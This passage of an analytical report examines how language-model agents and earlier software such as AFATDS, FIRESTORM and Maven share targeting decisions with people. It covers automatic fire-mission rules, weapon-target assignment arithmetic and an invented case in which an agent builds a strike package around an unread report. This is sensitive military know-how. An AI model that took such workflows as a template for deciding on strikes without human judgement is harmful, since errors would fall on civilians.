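# Language-model agents in military targeting: sensor tasking, target packages and the place of human decision

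## The targeting cycle, chat assistants and agents

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon to it and check the result. It has long been staff work, in which analysts read reports and build files, weapons specialists and lawyers comment on them, and a commander approves a list. Language models are programs that generate text by predicting what comes next. Armed forces first used them in targeting as chat assistants, which answer a person's questions and take no further action. They are now building and fielding language-model agents. An agent runs the same kind of model in a loop with other software, so it can search a database, send a drone to look at a road, propose a weapon and draft the strike order before a person sees any of it.

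Chat assistants are ordinary office software in the US military. In August 2026 the Pentagon announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Gemini in its department-wide portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). Demand for more automation comes largely from the volume of material to process. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's *Beyond Targeting* (2026) reports that an Army corps using the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main targeting software, later did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003.

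US commanders often promise what Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026: that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. How much that promise covers depends on how much other people, rules and software have determined before the final decision, which is already a great deal in the ordinary staff process.

### The joint targeting cycle

*Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for operations that involve more than one service, sets out the six-phase targeting cycle that US forces follow. The phases overlap, and staffs often run several at once.

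In the first phase, the commander states the operation's objectives and issues targeting guidance. The guidance covers priorities, the criteria staff use to identify a target, the actions units may take against it, and who else may approve targets.

Target development comes second. Analysts start from a whole system, such as an air defence network or a fuel industry, and work down to its components, then to single targets, then to the parts of each target that matter. They keep the results in an electronic folder. If a target has a high risk of being misidentified, the commander can ask the intelligence agencies to vet it, which means checking that it is what the folder describes. A board then validates each candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Targets that pass go onto a list, from which the air, land, sea and special operations commands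 nominate the ones they want struck. The staff merges the nominations into one ranked draft. A separate no-strike list holds protected places such as hospitals and schools.

In the third phase, specialists work out which weapons, and how many, would have the desired effect on each target. Trained staff also carry out collateral damage estimation, the US procedure for predicting civilian harm from a strike and deciding who must approve it. The Joint Chiefs use casualty estimates to inform that approval but do not allow them to be the only basis for it.

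In the fourth phase, the commander approves the ranked list, rejects it or approves it with changes, and planners then assign forces. Because target folders are long, the staff prepares summary briefs for the commander, along with a target package for each target. This file holds the intelligence, the weapon calculations, the estimate of civilian harm and the probability that the weapon reaches the target. Commanders were therefore approving strikes from summaries long before language models existed, but they could question the people who prepared them. The Joint Chiefs also want the intelligence agencies to have a second chance to raise concerns before the decision, especially when a long time has passed since the board validated the target.

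In the fifth phase, units plan and carry out the strikes. In the sixth, analysts assess the damage, the weapons' performance and any civilian harm, and may recommend another strike.

### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

Deliberate targeting deals with targets that the staff knows about and has planned for. Some are scheduled for a fixed time, while others are "on call", meaning that the plan is ready to use when the target appears. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that come up during the current period of operations, usually the present 24 hours. The staff may have already listed such a target without selecting it for that day, or may not have expected it at all.

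On paper, the same standards of evidence apply to planned and short-notice strikes. The Joint Chiefs concede that a target struck at short notice may have a less complete file, and they count a target as fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for attacking it. Whoever decides what is enough must therefore exercise a good deal of judgment under time pressure.

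For the most urgent cases, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force, the manual recommends making as many decisions as possible in advance. The commander sets criteria, and an officer on the scene applies them when something matches. So part of the judgement in dynamic targeting had already moved from a person looking at a target to a rule written earlier, with no particular target in view. With an agent, a model could make that judgement instead.

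### The kill chain

A single engagement runs through six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For a planned target, the staff mostly uses these steps to confirm decisions it has already made, but for a target of opportunity it has to make those decisions as it goes.

| Step | What happens | Who traditionally does it |
|---|---|---|
| Find | A sensor picks up something that may be a target | Sensor operators and analysts, following the intelligence staff's priorities |
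| Fix | Analysts point more sensors at it, identify it and pin down its position | Imagery and signals analysts |
| Track | Operators keep it in view and update the time left to act | Sensor operators |
| Target | Staff check legal and other restrictions, choose a weapon, estimate civilian harm and seek approval | Operations staff, weapons specialists and lawyers; a commander or delegate approves |
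| Engage | A unit receives the order and attacks | An aircrew, gun crew or other unit |
| Assess | Analysts make a first estimate of the damage | Intelligence analysts |

Operators sometimes have to repeat steps. If they lose track of a vehicle, they have to fix it again and perhaps find it again. Steps can also merge. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may run the whole chain by itself, with much less coordination and a shorter approval.

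The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe the find, fix, track and assess steps as heavy on sensors, and the target and engage steps as heavy on labour and decisions. Software would plausibly enter through the first group, where the work looks like data handling, but that group includes identification, which happens at the fix step. An analyst who identifies a lorry as a rocket carrier has settled most of what the commander will later weigh.

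### How a chat assistant answers a question

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. Developers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its predictions fit a huge body of writing, then train it further on examples of useful answers.

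This process gives the model no information about the current battlefield, so a military chat assistant runs a search before the model answers. The software looks for documents that match the question and pastes them above it, and the model writes its answer from the combined text. If the search misses a report, the answer will lack it. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) warns that such models produce false analysis in persuasive wording, which makes commanders and analysts more likely to accept it.

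NDTV describes one of the software company Palantir's demonstrations, in which the system alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery, and the analyst questions a chatbot that can draw on military data.

An invented case shows how an analyst and a chat assistant might divide the work. A patrol reports a covered lorry beside a disused brickworks, about ten kilometres from where the enemy fired rockets the night before. An analyst asks the assistant for everything on file about it. The assistant summarises three reports: the patrol's sighting, a local source's mention of night deliveries, and a satellite picture from two days ago that shows an empty yard. The analyst opens the originals and notices that the night deliveries went to the yard next door.

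She still wants a closer look, so she asks the collection manager for a drone. This officer turns intelligence questions into sensor tasks and ranks them. The manager has one drone and four requests, and puts hers second. An hour later an imagery analyst watches the video, sees men unloading long crates and calls the lorry a probable rocket carrier. A targeting officer opens a file and checks the no-strike list. A weapons specialist proposes a small guided bomb and estimates the civilian harm, a lawyer reads the file, and the commander decides. The model's only contribution to this process was one summary.

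### How an agent works

An Associated Press explainer in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025) observed that the meaning of "agentic" depends on who is selling the product. GAO's *AI Agents* (2025), a briefing from the audit office of the US Congress, notes that there is no agreed definition. In GAO's example, a customer-service chatbot can report where an order is, while an agent can work with other software and process the return.

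The model inside an agent only produces text, as it does in a chat assistant, but the program around it can act on that text. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools with descriptions, such as searching a database, requesting a drone or looking up available weapons. The model writes a plan and then a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The program runs the call and adds the result to the text, which the model reads before writing the next step. This loop continues until the model produces a final answer or reaches a point where its instructions require a person. People choose which tools the program offers and which of them need someone's consent, and those settings determine how far an agent can go alone.

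The growing text serves as the agent's short-term memory, and designers often add a store of notes that lasts from one task to the next. In later steps, the agent takes what is already in memory as given, so it treats a wrong label from step three as fact at step six.

Larger jobs may need several agents and an orchestrator, which is software that splits a goal into tasks and assigns them to several agents or vehicles. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, outlines one for merging sensor data. One component is told that the task is to follow trucks in open country. It then receives a radar speed of 45 miles an hour and a camera speed of 38, and infers that both sensors are probably detecting the same truck. Older software would have needed a hand-written rule for that pair of sensors.

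A commander can also give an agent new goals during an operation. With earlier systems, programmers had to foresee what a commander might care about, such as a vehicle crossing a line, and code it before deployment. Davidovic gives the example of a commander who says in the middle of an operation that there may be a hostage on one of these trucks. The agent then works out which sensors could help answer the question and tasks them. She acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have taken such designs. The US programmes are moving in that direction, including Agent Network and the tool Tucker described in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026).

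Suppose the analyst in the lorry example instead asks an agent to find out whether the vehicle at the brickworks supplies the rocket launchers, and to prepare options against it. The agent searches the reports and finds the same three. Its plan calls for a current picture, so it queries the drone-control software, which offers a drone in nine minutes if that drone leaves the road it is watching. The agent accepts and passes the video to an image classifier, which returns "rocket carrier" with a score of 84 per cent. This is above the 80 per cent threshold in the agent's instructions, so it continues. It looks up the weapons within range, runs the harm estimate for two of them, searches the no-strike list and finds no match, picks the smaller bomb and drafts the order. Less than twenty minutes after the analyst typed her request, the commander's screen shows a picture, a label, a weapon, a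 harm estimate and a button to approve the order.

Nobody opened the report about the night deliveries. The agent put it in the package as supporting evidence.

### Five decisions

Both versions contain the same five decisions, and the commander makes the last one in each.

| Decision | With the chat assistant | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | The commander's guidance and the analyst | The commander's guidance, the analyst's one-sentence goal and the agent's reading of it |
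| Where to look | The collection manager | The agent |
| What the thing is | An imagery analyst | An image classifier and a threshold |
| What to use against it | A weapons specialist | The agent |
| Whether to strike | The commander | The commander |

Each row is a decision point, where a person or system settles a question that later steps take as given. The threshold in the third row is a rule that a person chose, perhaps months earlier and certainly without this lorry in mind. Neither "automated" nor "human-set" fully describes the identification, because a person chose the rule but nobody judged this particular vehicle.

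Of the five, the choice of where to look is probably the easiest to overlook, because the target package doesn't show what was left unobserved. When the agent moved the drone, it left a road unwatched. In the first version, the collection manager had to weigh three other requests. In the second, the commander saw good video of a brickworks and had no reason to ask about the road.

The retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. The second version of the lorry story fits both descriptions, because the commander kept the decision to strike but software determined most of what that decision was based on. Davidovic goes further and argues that agents of this kind displace human judgement in whatever part of the chain they run. The word "control" is too coarse to settle that disagreement,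 so this report examines the later cases by asking whether a person, a rule written in advance or a model made each of these five decisions.

### Ranking a list of targets

Some systems fall between chat assistants and agents. In March 2026 a US defence official described to MIT Technology Review a chatbot layer that ranks a list of targets. It doesn't send drones or draft orders, so it is a chat assistant by the definitions above, but its answer is a proposal about what to strike first. The idea was close to current practice. The Brennan Center wrote in the same month that the Pentagon was reportedly using AI to recommend and prioritise hundreds of targets in Iran, and Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, state that Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Maven in that war.

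A target's rank matters in the targeting cycle because a draft list often holds more targets than the force can attack in the period it covers. The staff draws a cut line where it expects aircraft and munitions to run out. Targets above the line will probably be struck and those below it will probably wait, though urgent new targets and changing priorities can override the order. A model that moves an entry from sixtieth place to twentieth may therefore determine whether the target is struck that day. The commander who approves the list can move the entry back, but needs a reason to do so, which is usually somewhere in the target's folder.

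## Artillery software that paired weapons with targets before language models

Armies had software that ranked targets and chose weapons for them decades before language models. The main American example is the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS), which the US Army cleared for production in December 1995. It works from lists, weights and limits that officers enter before firing begins, and contains no language model. With some settings, it can send a battery an order to fire without anyone looking at the order first.

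Artillery was suited to early automation because gun crews mostly fire at things they can't see, so much of the work consists of short standard messages and arithmetic. An observer or a radar reports a location, a fire direction centre decides whether and how to attack it, and someone turns that decision into settings for the guns.

### From TACFIRE to AFATDS

In the late 1960s the Army hired Litton Industries to build a forerunner called TACFIRE, the tactical fire direction system. According to The Field Artilleryman's *TACFIRE* (1971), guns and ammunition had become accurate and quick, but planning and directing fire had not kept up, and units had more intelligence than they could analyse in time. General Votel made much the same complaint about Central Command almost half a century later. TACFIRE put computers in artillery battalions and at each division's artillery headquarters. According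 to GAO's *Review of Army's Efforts To Develop TACFIRE* (1978), the Army completed the system in January 1978, after more than ten years, but problems with communications, maintenance, equipment and software remained, and the Army planned to field different equipment from what it had just tested.

Boutelle and Filak (1996) explain in *AFATDS* that the newer system moved the more important targets to the front of the queue, so units no longer had to handle requests in the order they arrived. It also compared different kinds of fire support, including mortars, naval guns and aircraft. In performance tests it processed missions in 10 to 50 per cent of the time that Army training standards allow. Boutelle managed the programme for the Army, so that figure comes from an interested party.

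### One fire request

The U.S. Marine Corps' *Tactics, Techniques, And Procedures for Field Artillery Target Acquisition*, a 2002 manual shared with the Army, gives AFATDS's rules in enough detail to follow a single request. Suppose a radar tracks an enemy rocket in flight and traces it back to the launcher. The radar sends AFATDS a fixed-format message with the location, the time, the type of target and an estimate of how far off the location may be. The message can be a call for fire, which requests an attack, or an intelligence report, which only gives what the radar found.

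AFATDS first checks whether an active mission already covers the target, and if so recommends refusing the new one. Then it applies the commander's target selection standards, which require a small enough location error, a recent enough report, and an observer whom the staff's database lists as reliable for this type of target. The program always applies these standards to intelligence reports, but applies them to calls for fire only if the operator has selected that option. When someone types in a target at an AFATDS terminal, the program assumes the source is reliable.

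A report that fails goes onto a list of suspect targets. If a later report fits it, the two together can produce a call for fire. A report that passes may become a fire mission by itself if its target type is on the high-payoff list, which holds the targets whose loss would most help the friendly plan. Staff can also mark an area on the map and have the program generate a mission once radar has located a set number of targets inside it. In each case, the guns may receive a request that no observer made.

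AFATDS next calculates the mission's value. Staff give every category of target a weight from 0 to 100, and high-payoff targets rank above the others. If the highest ordinary weight is 95 and the staff give rocket launchers an extra 20, a launcher counts as 115. The mission's value also depends on where the target is, which unit's requests have priority and whether the target was already "on call". The program then compares this value with a cutoff for each kind of weapon. In the manual's example, a mission worth 34 is above the artillery's cutoff of 30 but below the naval guns' cutoff of 50, so the program won't recommend a ship.

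The next step is to choose a unit and munition. The U.S. Army's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Field Artillery Battalion* (2001) explains that the program holds data on how much of each kind of ammunition is needed for a given effect on a given target. It looks for units within range that have suitable shells and applies the commander's preferences, such as saving one type of shell for later. The request passes through the command posts between the sensor and the guns, where the software or its operators check it against boundaries and restricted areas. The battalion's fire direction centre then issues the fire order, a computer at the battery or on the weapon converts it into firing data, and the crew fires.

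*Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995) describes a request to fire through an air corridor. An intelligence system reports an enemy surface-to-surface missile to an Army corps headquarters. AFATDS finds the target on the high-payoff list and picks a weapon, then shows the operator an amber warning because the weapon's path would cross the corridor. The operator clicks "OK", and the program sends a message to Army liaison staff at the air headquarters. Another operator there clicks an icon of a handshake and approves or denies the request. If it is approved, the mission goes to the firing unit.

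The two people who acted in that sequence were both dealing with the air corridor, and neither had to judge whether the target was a missile. An operator could click on the target to read its database entry, but the procedure didn't require it. Hughes adds that the corps could remove its own operator's step, and that the designers had planned for the system to run that way.

### Where the program stops for a person

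Boutelle and Filak explain that AFATDS operators can specify the points and conditions at which a person must act before a mission continues. A commander can therefore approve every mission, or let any mission that meets set criteria go forward automatically.

The U.S. Army recommends tight control when guns or ammunition are scarce, when an operation is at a critical stage or when the rules of engagement are restrictive. Most missions then stop for review at each command post, or at least at the brigade's fire support staff and the battalion's fire direction centre. Critical missions that the staff has designated in advance still go through without stopping. When speed matters more, staff can loosen the rules so that most missions pass straight through, or set up a "quickfire" channel from a sensor to a firing unit, such as from a radar to the guns that will shoot back. Headquarters that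 the channel bypasses receive a notice of each mission.

Commanders could choose which missions to stop, but the Army wrote in its manual that "human intervention is not usually recommended", because the designers had meant AFATDS to plan and execute automatically. The fire direction officer could approve an attack "either through intervention or pre-established standards". With pre-established standards, the officer approved a class of attacks beforehand, and the program applied that approval to each target that fit.

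In the story of the lorry at the brickworks, software made most of the choices but the commander decided whether to strike. AFATDS could already make that decision in the 1990s, but the other four were divided differently. The commander's staff chose what to look for and where to point the radars, an observer or a sensor supplied the target's type, and the program chose the weapon.

It is hard to say whether a rule written in advance counts as a human decision. One argument that it does is that the officers who write the criteria may have hours to think and colleagues to consult, while an operator with a queue of warnings has seconds. The rule also gives the same result in similar cases, and an investigator can read it afterwards. The Army took this view when it wrote that automating fire control changes how artillerymen work but not what they do.

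People write rules for the situation they expect. According to the same Army manual, a change on the battlefield can make earlier guidance "inadequate or even dangerously wrong", for instance when new enemy units arrive or expected ammunition does not arrive. The manual therefore instructs fire direction officers to keep asking for new guidance, and notes that this is easier to forget with a computer than with manual methods. An officer using AFATDS may not look at the guidance again until something goes wrong, whereas one who works out each mission by hand has to think about it every time.

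Automatic forwarding also caused trouble in rehearsals. A practice mission could trigger messages to units outside the exercise, which could not distinguish them from real messages unless warned. Some of the messages were intelligence reports of the kind that AFATDS can turn into fire missions.

So a rule is a human decision about a type of target, and its reliability depends on how well the actual target fits that type. The fit is usually good for a radar track of a rocket in flight, because the enemy has just fired, but it would be much weaker for a covered lorry. The manuals contain instructions, not records of how often units let missions run without a stop. AFCEA, a military communications and electronics association, reports that platoons and batteries used AFATDS to direct fire, while battalions and higher headquarters used it mainly to keep track of friendly and enemy forces.

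### The weapon-target assignment problem

Matching one target to one gun is fairly simple. It gets harder when several weapons and several targets compete, because a weapon that goes to one target is no longer available for another. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem and write it as follows:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × ∏ⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Vᵢ is the value of target i, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type j destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of that type the plan assigns to it. The term in brackets is the chance that the target survives one such weapon. Multiplying these terms together gives the chance that it survives everything sent at it, assuming that each shot succeeds or fails independently. Multiplying that chance by the target's value and adding up the results for all targets gives the total value the planner expects to survive. The plan can't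 split a weapon or use more of any type than the force has.

In a simple example, two weapons are available against two targets. Target A is worth 10 and target B is worth 8. Weapon 1 has a 0.8 chance of destroying A and a 0.7 chance of destroying B. Weapon 2 has a 0.7 chance of destroying A but only a 0.1 chance of destroying B. The table gives the expected value destroyed under each plan, first with B worth 8 and then with B worth 1.

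| Plan | B is worth 8 | B is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both weapons at A | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| Weapon 1 at A, weapon 2 at B | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Weapon 1 at B, weapon 2 at A | 12.6 | 7.7 |
| Both weapons at B | 5.8 | 0.7 |

When target B is valued at 8, the best plan assigns weapon 1 to B and weapon 2 to A, because weapon 2 is nearly as good as weapon 1 against A but almost useless against B. When B is valued at 1, both weapons go to A.

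Both columns use the same weapons and odds. They differ only in the value of B, which is a human judgement. The plan switches when B is worth about 3.4, so an officer who enters 3 instead of 4 has decided that B will be left alone. The officer may have entered that value days earlier, for a whole category of targets. The formula has no term for civilians, so planners who want to protect them have to add limits to it or take targets off the list before the calculation starts.

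The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method finds the best answer quickly in every large case. Two weapons and two targets allow only the four plans in the table, but twenty different weapons and twenty targets allow about 10²⁶. For small and medium cases, planners can use exact methods that rule out whole groups of plans at once. For larger cases, they usually accept a good plan that may not be the best.

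A common shortcut is to make the most valuable assignment first, then the next most valuable, and so on. In the example with B at 8, this method first sends weapon 1 to A, for a gain of 8. Weapon 2 would then add 1.4 at A or 0.8 at B, so it also goes to A. The total gain is 9.4, a quarter less than under the best plan. A second step that tries moving one weapon at a time would fix this by shifting weapon 1 to B.

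The manuals describe AFATDS as ranking missions and then finding a suitable unit and munition for each. This seems closer to the shortcut of assigning weapons one target at a time than to optimizing all the assignments together. The system also selects weapons to achieve a level of effect the staff has chosen, such as suppressing or destroying the target, rather than to maximize expected value.

### GIS Arta and FIRESTORM

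Newer systems have brought the same kind of matching to cheaper devices and more sensors. Ukrainian programmers built GIS Arta with some involvement from British digital-map companies. Ukraine's forces have used it to coordinate artillery against the Russian invasion of 2022. Scouts can report targets from ordinary smartphones, and the guns don't have to stand close together. Observers have compared GIS Arta to Adler, the German artillery software that can exchange data with AFATDS.

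Press reports give GIS Arta's targeting time as about one minute, but they don't make clear when the timing starts or how many missions the figure covers. Ukraine has not published a manual showing how the software ranks targets or at what point an officer must approve a shot. The figure is plausible, since AFATDS was processing missions quickly in the 1990s, but a fast targeting time is little evidence of who makes which decisions.

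The US Army's FIRESTORM is better documented, though mostly through demonstrations. AFCEA's *FIRESTORM AI System Prepares for Joint Role* (2021) describes software that takes in sensor data, maps the battlefield and recommends the best weapon for each target. It was still a research project then, with no formal acquisition programme. The Army showed it in September 2020 at Project Convergence, an exercise in the Arizona desert. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Ambitious Demo Links Weapons On Future Battlefield* describes one phase in which drones launched from a stand-in for a future scout helicopter looked for air defences and passed the data on. FIRESTORM then recommended the weapon best placed to hit the air defences.

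FIRESTORM may have done more than match weapons with targets. Stars and Stripes' *In Arizona desert, the Army prepares to fight much faster* describes a demonstration in which a satellite spotted an object, and the software identified it as an enemy air defence weapon, gave it priority and recommended a howitzer. A commander then decided to strike. Major General John George, who headed the Army's Combat Capabilities Development Command, gave a slightly different account to Warrior Maven, a defence news site. He said the drone's own recognition software determined the target, FIRESTORM chose the weapon and a human operator gave the order to fire. In both accounts, software identified the target before a person was involved.

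The reported times measure different things. AFCEA reports that relaying data back to the troops took 32 seconds, compared with almost 20 minutes with earlier technology. Army developers told Fox News that they had cut the whole process from sensor to weapon from as much as 20 minutes to as little as 20 seconds "in some cases". Stars and Stripes puts the satellite demonstration at under a minute, including the commander's decision and the firing. All these figures come from a test range. According to Fox News, Army engineers were monitoring the code that carried the targeting data, and Roque (2020), who watched the event for the defence publication Janes, reported multiple misfires.

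The demonstrations are good evidence that software can pass data and propose weapons much faster than a staff can. They are weak evidence about reliability in combat, and even weaker evidence about the quality of the commander's decision. If the whole sequence takes less than a minute, the commander has only part of that minute to weigh a target that software has already identified. The US Air Force tested AI on a similar matching task in 2025.

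### What the matching software cannot do

Someone has to put information into AFATDS's format before the system can use it. AFATDS can compare a location error with a limit, but it can't work out from a patrol's report what the patrol saw. The U.S. Army tells battalions to choose patient people with good communication skills to handle requests from untrained observers, who are often under fire when they call. They turn a hurried radio call into a location, a target type and a request that the system can process. An analyst would have had to do something similar with the local source's mention of night deliveries at the brickworks before AFATDS could use it.

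The program can't reinterpret its guidance either. The staff must first turn the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, into lists and weights. If the commander decides mid-battle that a bridge is worth more intact than destroyed, the bridge keeps its old weight until somebody changes it. Public descriptions of GIS Arta and FIRESTORM don't suggest that either system could update the weight on its own.

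AFATDS puts a doubtful radar report on the suspect list and compares it with whatever else arrives, until the report is too old to use. An analyst might ask for a drone, look up what was at that location last week or call the nearest unit, but AFATDS does not decide what to investigate.

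## US programmes for targeting agents, 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the Pentagon began paying for software agents that, unlike AFATDS, would search for information, scanning intelligence, drafting plans and offering options to a commander. Most of this work still consists of contracts, prototypes and announcements. The main exception is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 campaign against Iran. Palantir has gradually added language models to it.

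### Thunderforge

In October 2024 the Belfer Center published *AI's New Frontier in War Planning* by Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey, two US officers on fellowships at Harvard. The paper proposed agents that would draft courses of action, which are plans that specify which forces do what, when and with which weapons. The agents would also help set priorities on the joint target list as the battle changed, and write the orders once a commander had chosen a plan. Farnell and Coffey expected this to save hundreds of hours of staff work in each planning cycle. They acknowledged that the military had much to learn about the risks, but wanted it to start anyway and deal with problems as they arose.

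That same year the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, asked companies for something similar. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025), the unit wanted software that could summarise large volumes of information, find patterns in it, draft plans and orders, and compare courses of action in automated wargames. In March 2025 it gave the contract for the project, Thunderforge, to Scale AI. Anduril supplies its data-sharing software, and Microsoft and Scale supply the language models. The first customers are Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters that would run a war with China or Russia, respectively.

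Thunderforge supports the planning of campaigns rather than single strikes. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) lists material that planners need, such as target locations, readiness reports, transport timetables, bridge load limits, and stocks of ammunition and spare parts. Much of it sits in old computer systems that can't exchange data, so officers spend hundreds of hours collecting it. The language models would pull out the details and write drafts for the staff to review. Of the five decisions in the lorry story, this affects what to look for, because a campaign plan sets priorities for intelligence, and what to use, because a course of action assigns forces and weapons. It doesn't affect identification or the decision to strike.

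Indo-Pacific Command brought Thunderforge into Pacific Sentry, its annual headquarters exercise against a simulated enemy, in 2025. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) that his staff already used language models to assess courses of action and would add Thunderforge's agents and simulations in the second half of the exercise. He called a language model "just a stepping stone to agentic warfare". In Thunderforge's design, several agents criticise a war plan from the viewpoint of different kinds of forces and point out weaknesses that the planners overlooked. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which quotes the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports that the command tried some functions in a tabletop exercise in June. The project was then at an early stage, and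 links to internal databases and official simulations were still to come. Trying Thunderforge in an exercise is not evidence that it produces better plans.

Scale wants its agents to do more. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post on the company's blog, describes a design in which a crude sensor picks up something odd and the software immediately sends a better sensor to check. The agent would then decide where to look, as the collection manager did in the first version of the lorry story. Other agents would run thousands of simulations overnight and revise plans as the battle changed.

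Tadross and Jonker want commanders to move from being "in the loop", where they review each piece of data, to being "on the loop", where they set the aims and supervise the software's logic. They argue that this doesn't give up control, because it frees commanders to think about strategy. Their argument works if reviewing data is mostly drudgery, but sometimes it isn't. The analyst in the lorry story learned that the night deliveries had gone to the yard next door only because she opened the original reports.

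### The 2025 contracts and the January 2026 strategy

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The stated purpose was to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas" (Breaking Defense, *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief*, 2025). The office didn't say which areas. It had earlier made clear that it wanted AI for both office work and military functions, so the contracts could lead to agents for payroll or for targeting. The contracts covered access to models and engineers, and assigned none of the five decisions to software.

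In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a more specific strategy for making the US military an "AI-first" force. The strategy, published by the Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, set up seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, would develop and experiment with agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". That range covers all five decisions. The term "decision support" allows for people to make them, but the strategy doesn't specify which ones people must make.

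Hegseth demanded a demonstration by real users within six months and monthly progress reports. He also wanted forces to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. A board that met monthly could waive any requirement that wasn't in law, and he listed testing and certification among the areas where the department had to remove obstacles. The AI office had to measure how quickly projects deployed software, how much people used it and what effect it had on missions, but he did not order a count of errors.

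The strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth didn't define "alignment", which AI researchers use to mean how well a system's behaviour matches what people want from it. If he meant that, he was willing to field an agent that sometimes misreads its instructions, and someone on the staff would have to notice when it did.

Fielding software early is reasonable because developers learn from people who use it for real work. Cameron Stanley, who runs the AI office, made this case to a House subcommittee in May. His *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) attributes Maven's success to engineers who sat with analysts, studied how they worked and built tools around that work. But this learning depends on users noticing that something is wrong. Analysts will complain about a slow screen or a mislabelled tank, but they are much less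 likely to report a document that an agent failed to open, because they won't know it exists.

### What Maven joins together

Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to analyse drone video with software. Stanley recalls that analysts often spent sixteen-hour days searching the video for small anomalies. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, says that Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and that Palantir took over soon afterwards. "Maven" refers to the whole programme, including image-recognition models from various suppliers, while the Maven Smart System is the software that staff use on their screens.

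CSIS cites a 2022 estimate by the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

The Maven Smart System puts data from many sources on one map, including satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals, written reports and the positions of friendly forces. At Central Command it drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown. Stanley said in March 2026 that the work Maven does had previously taken eight or nine separate systems.

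The map is built on what Palantir calls an ontology, a layer that connects data and models to the real things they describe. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, chose Maven largely for this feature. An ontology can link a picture, an intercept and an old report about the same building to one entry. This saves a great deal of searching, but if the entry describes the building wrongly, every tool that reads it starts with the same error.

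### From a detection to a strike order

In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, as CSIS describes them, a computer-vision model finds a possible target in live video and draws a yellow box around it. A person can confirm or correct the label. The user then selects the target, and the software lists nearby aircraft or other units that could attack it, comparing them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the sensor feeds. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that Maven also generated courses of action in the Iran campaign, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

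In the terms of the joint targeting cycle, selecting the boxed object in effect nominates a target, choosing the aircraft is weapon-target pairing, and the order gives a unit its task. Several offices used to share this work, but one person can now do it on one screen.

| Decision | What Maven does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| What to look for | Flags the kinds of object its image models can recognise | The commander and staff set priorities |
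| Where to look | Shows sensor feeds and detections on one map | Staff choose where to send sensors |
| What the thing is | Proposes a label | An analyst confirms or corrects it |
| What to use against it | Ranks the available units | A user chooses one |
| Whether to strike | Carries the order | A commander or delegate decides |

The Maven demonstrations are more conservative than AFATDS on its automatic settings, because a person has to click at each stage. But at the identification and weapons stages, the software makes a proposal and the person responds to it. Agreeing with a label takes less effort than working out what a blurred shape is, so an analyst with hundreds of labels to check has a strong incentive to agree.

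CSIS's account of the demonstrations doesn't mention the validation board, the lawyer or the collateral damage estimate that the Joint Chiefs require between choosing a target and striking it. The omission is weak evidence about what staffs do, since demonstrations are meant to show off software. CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but most of its evidence is about speed and staff numbers. In its best-known example, 20 people matched a targeting cell of 2,000, but the 20 were in an Army corps on exercises in 2023 and 2024, while the larger cell fought a real war.

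### Where Palantir added language models

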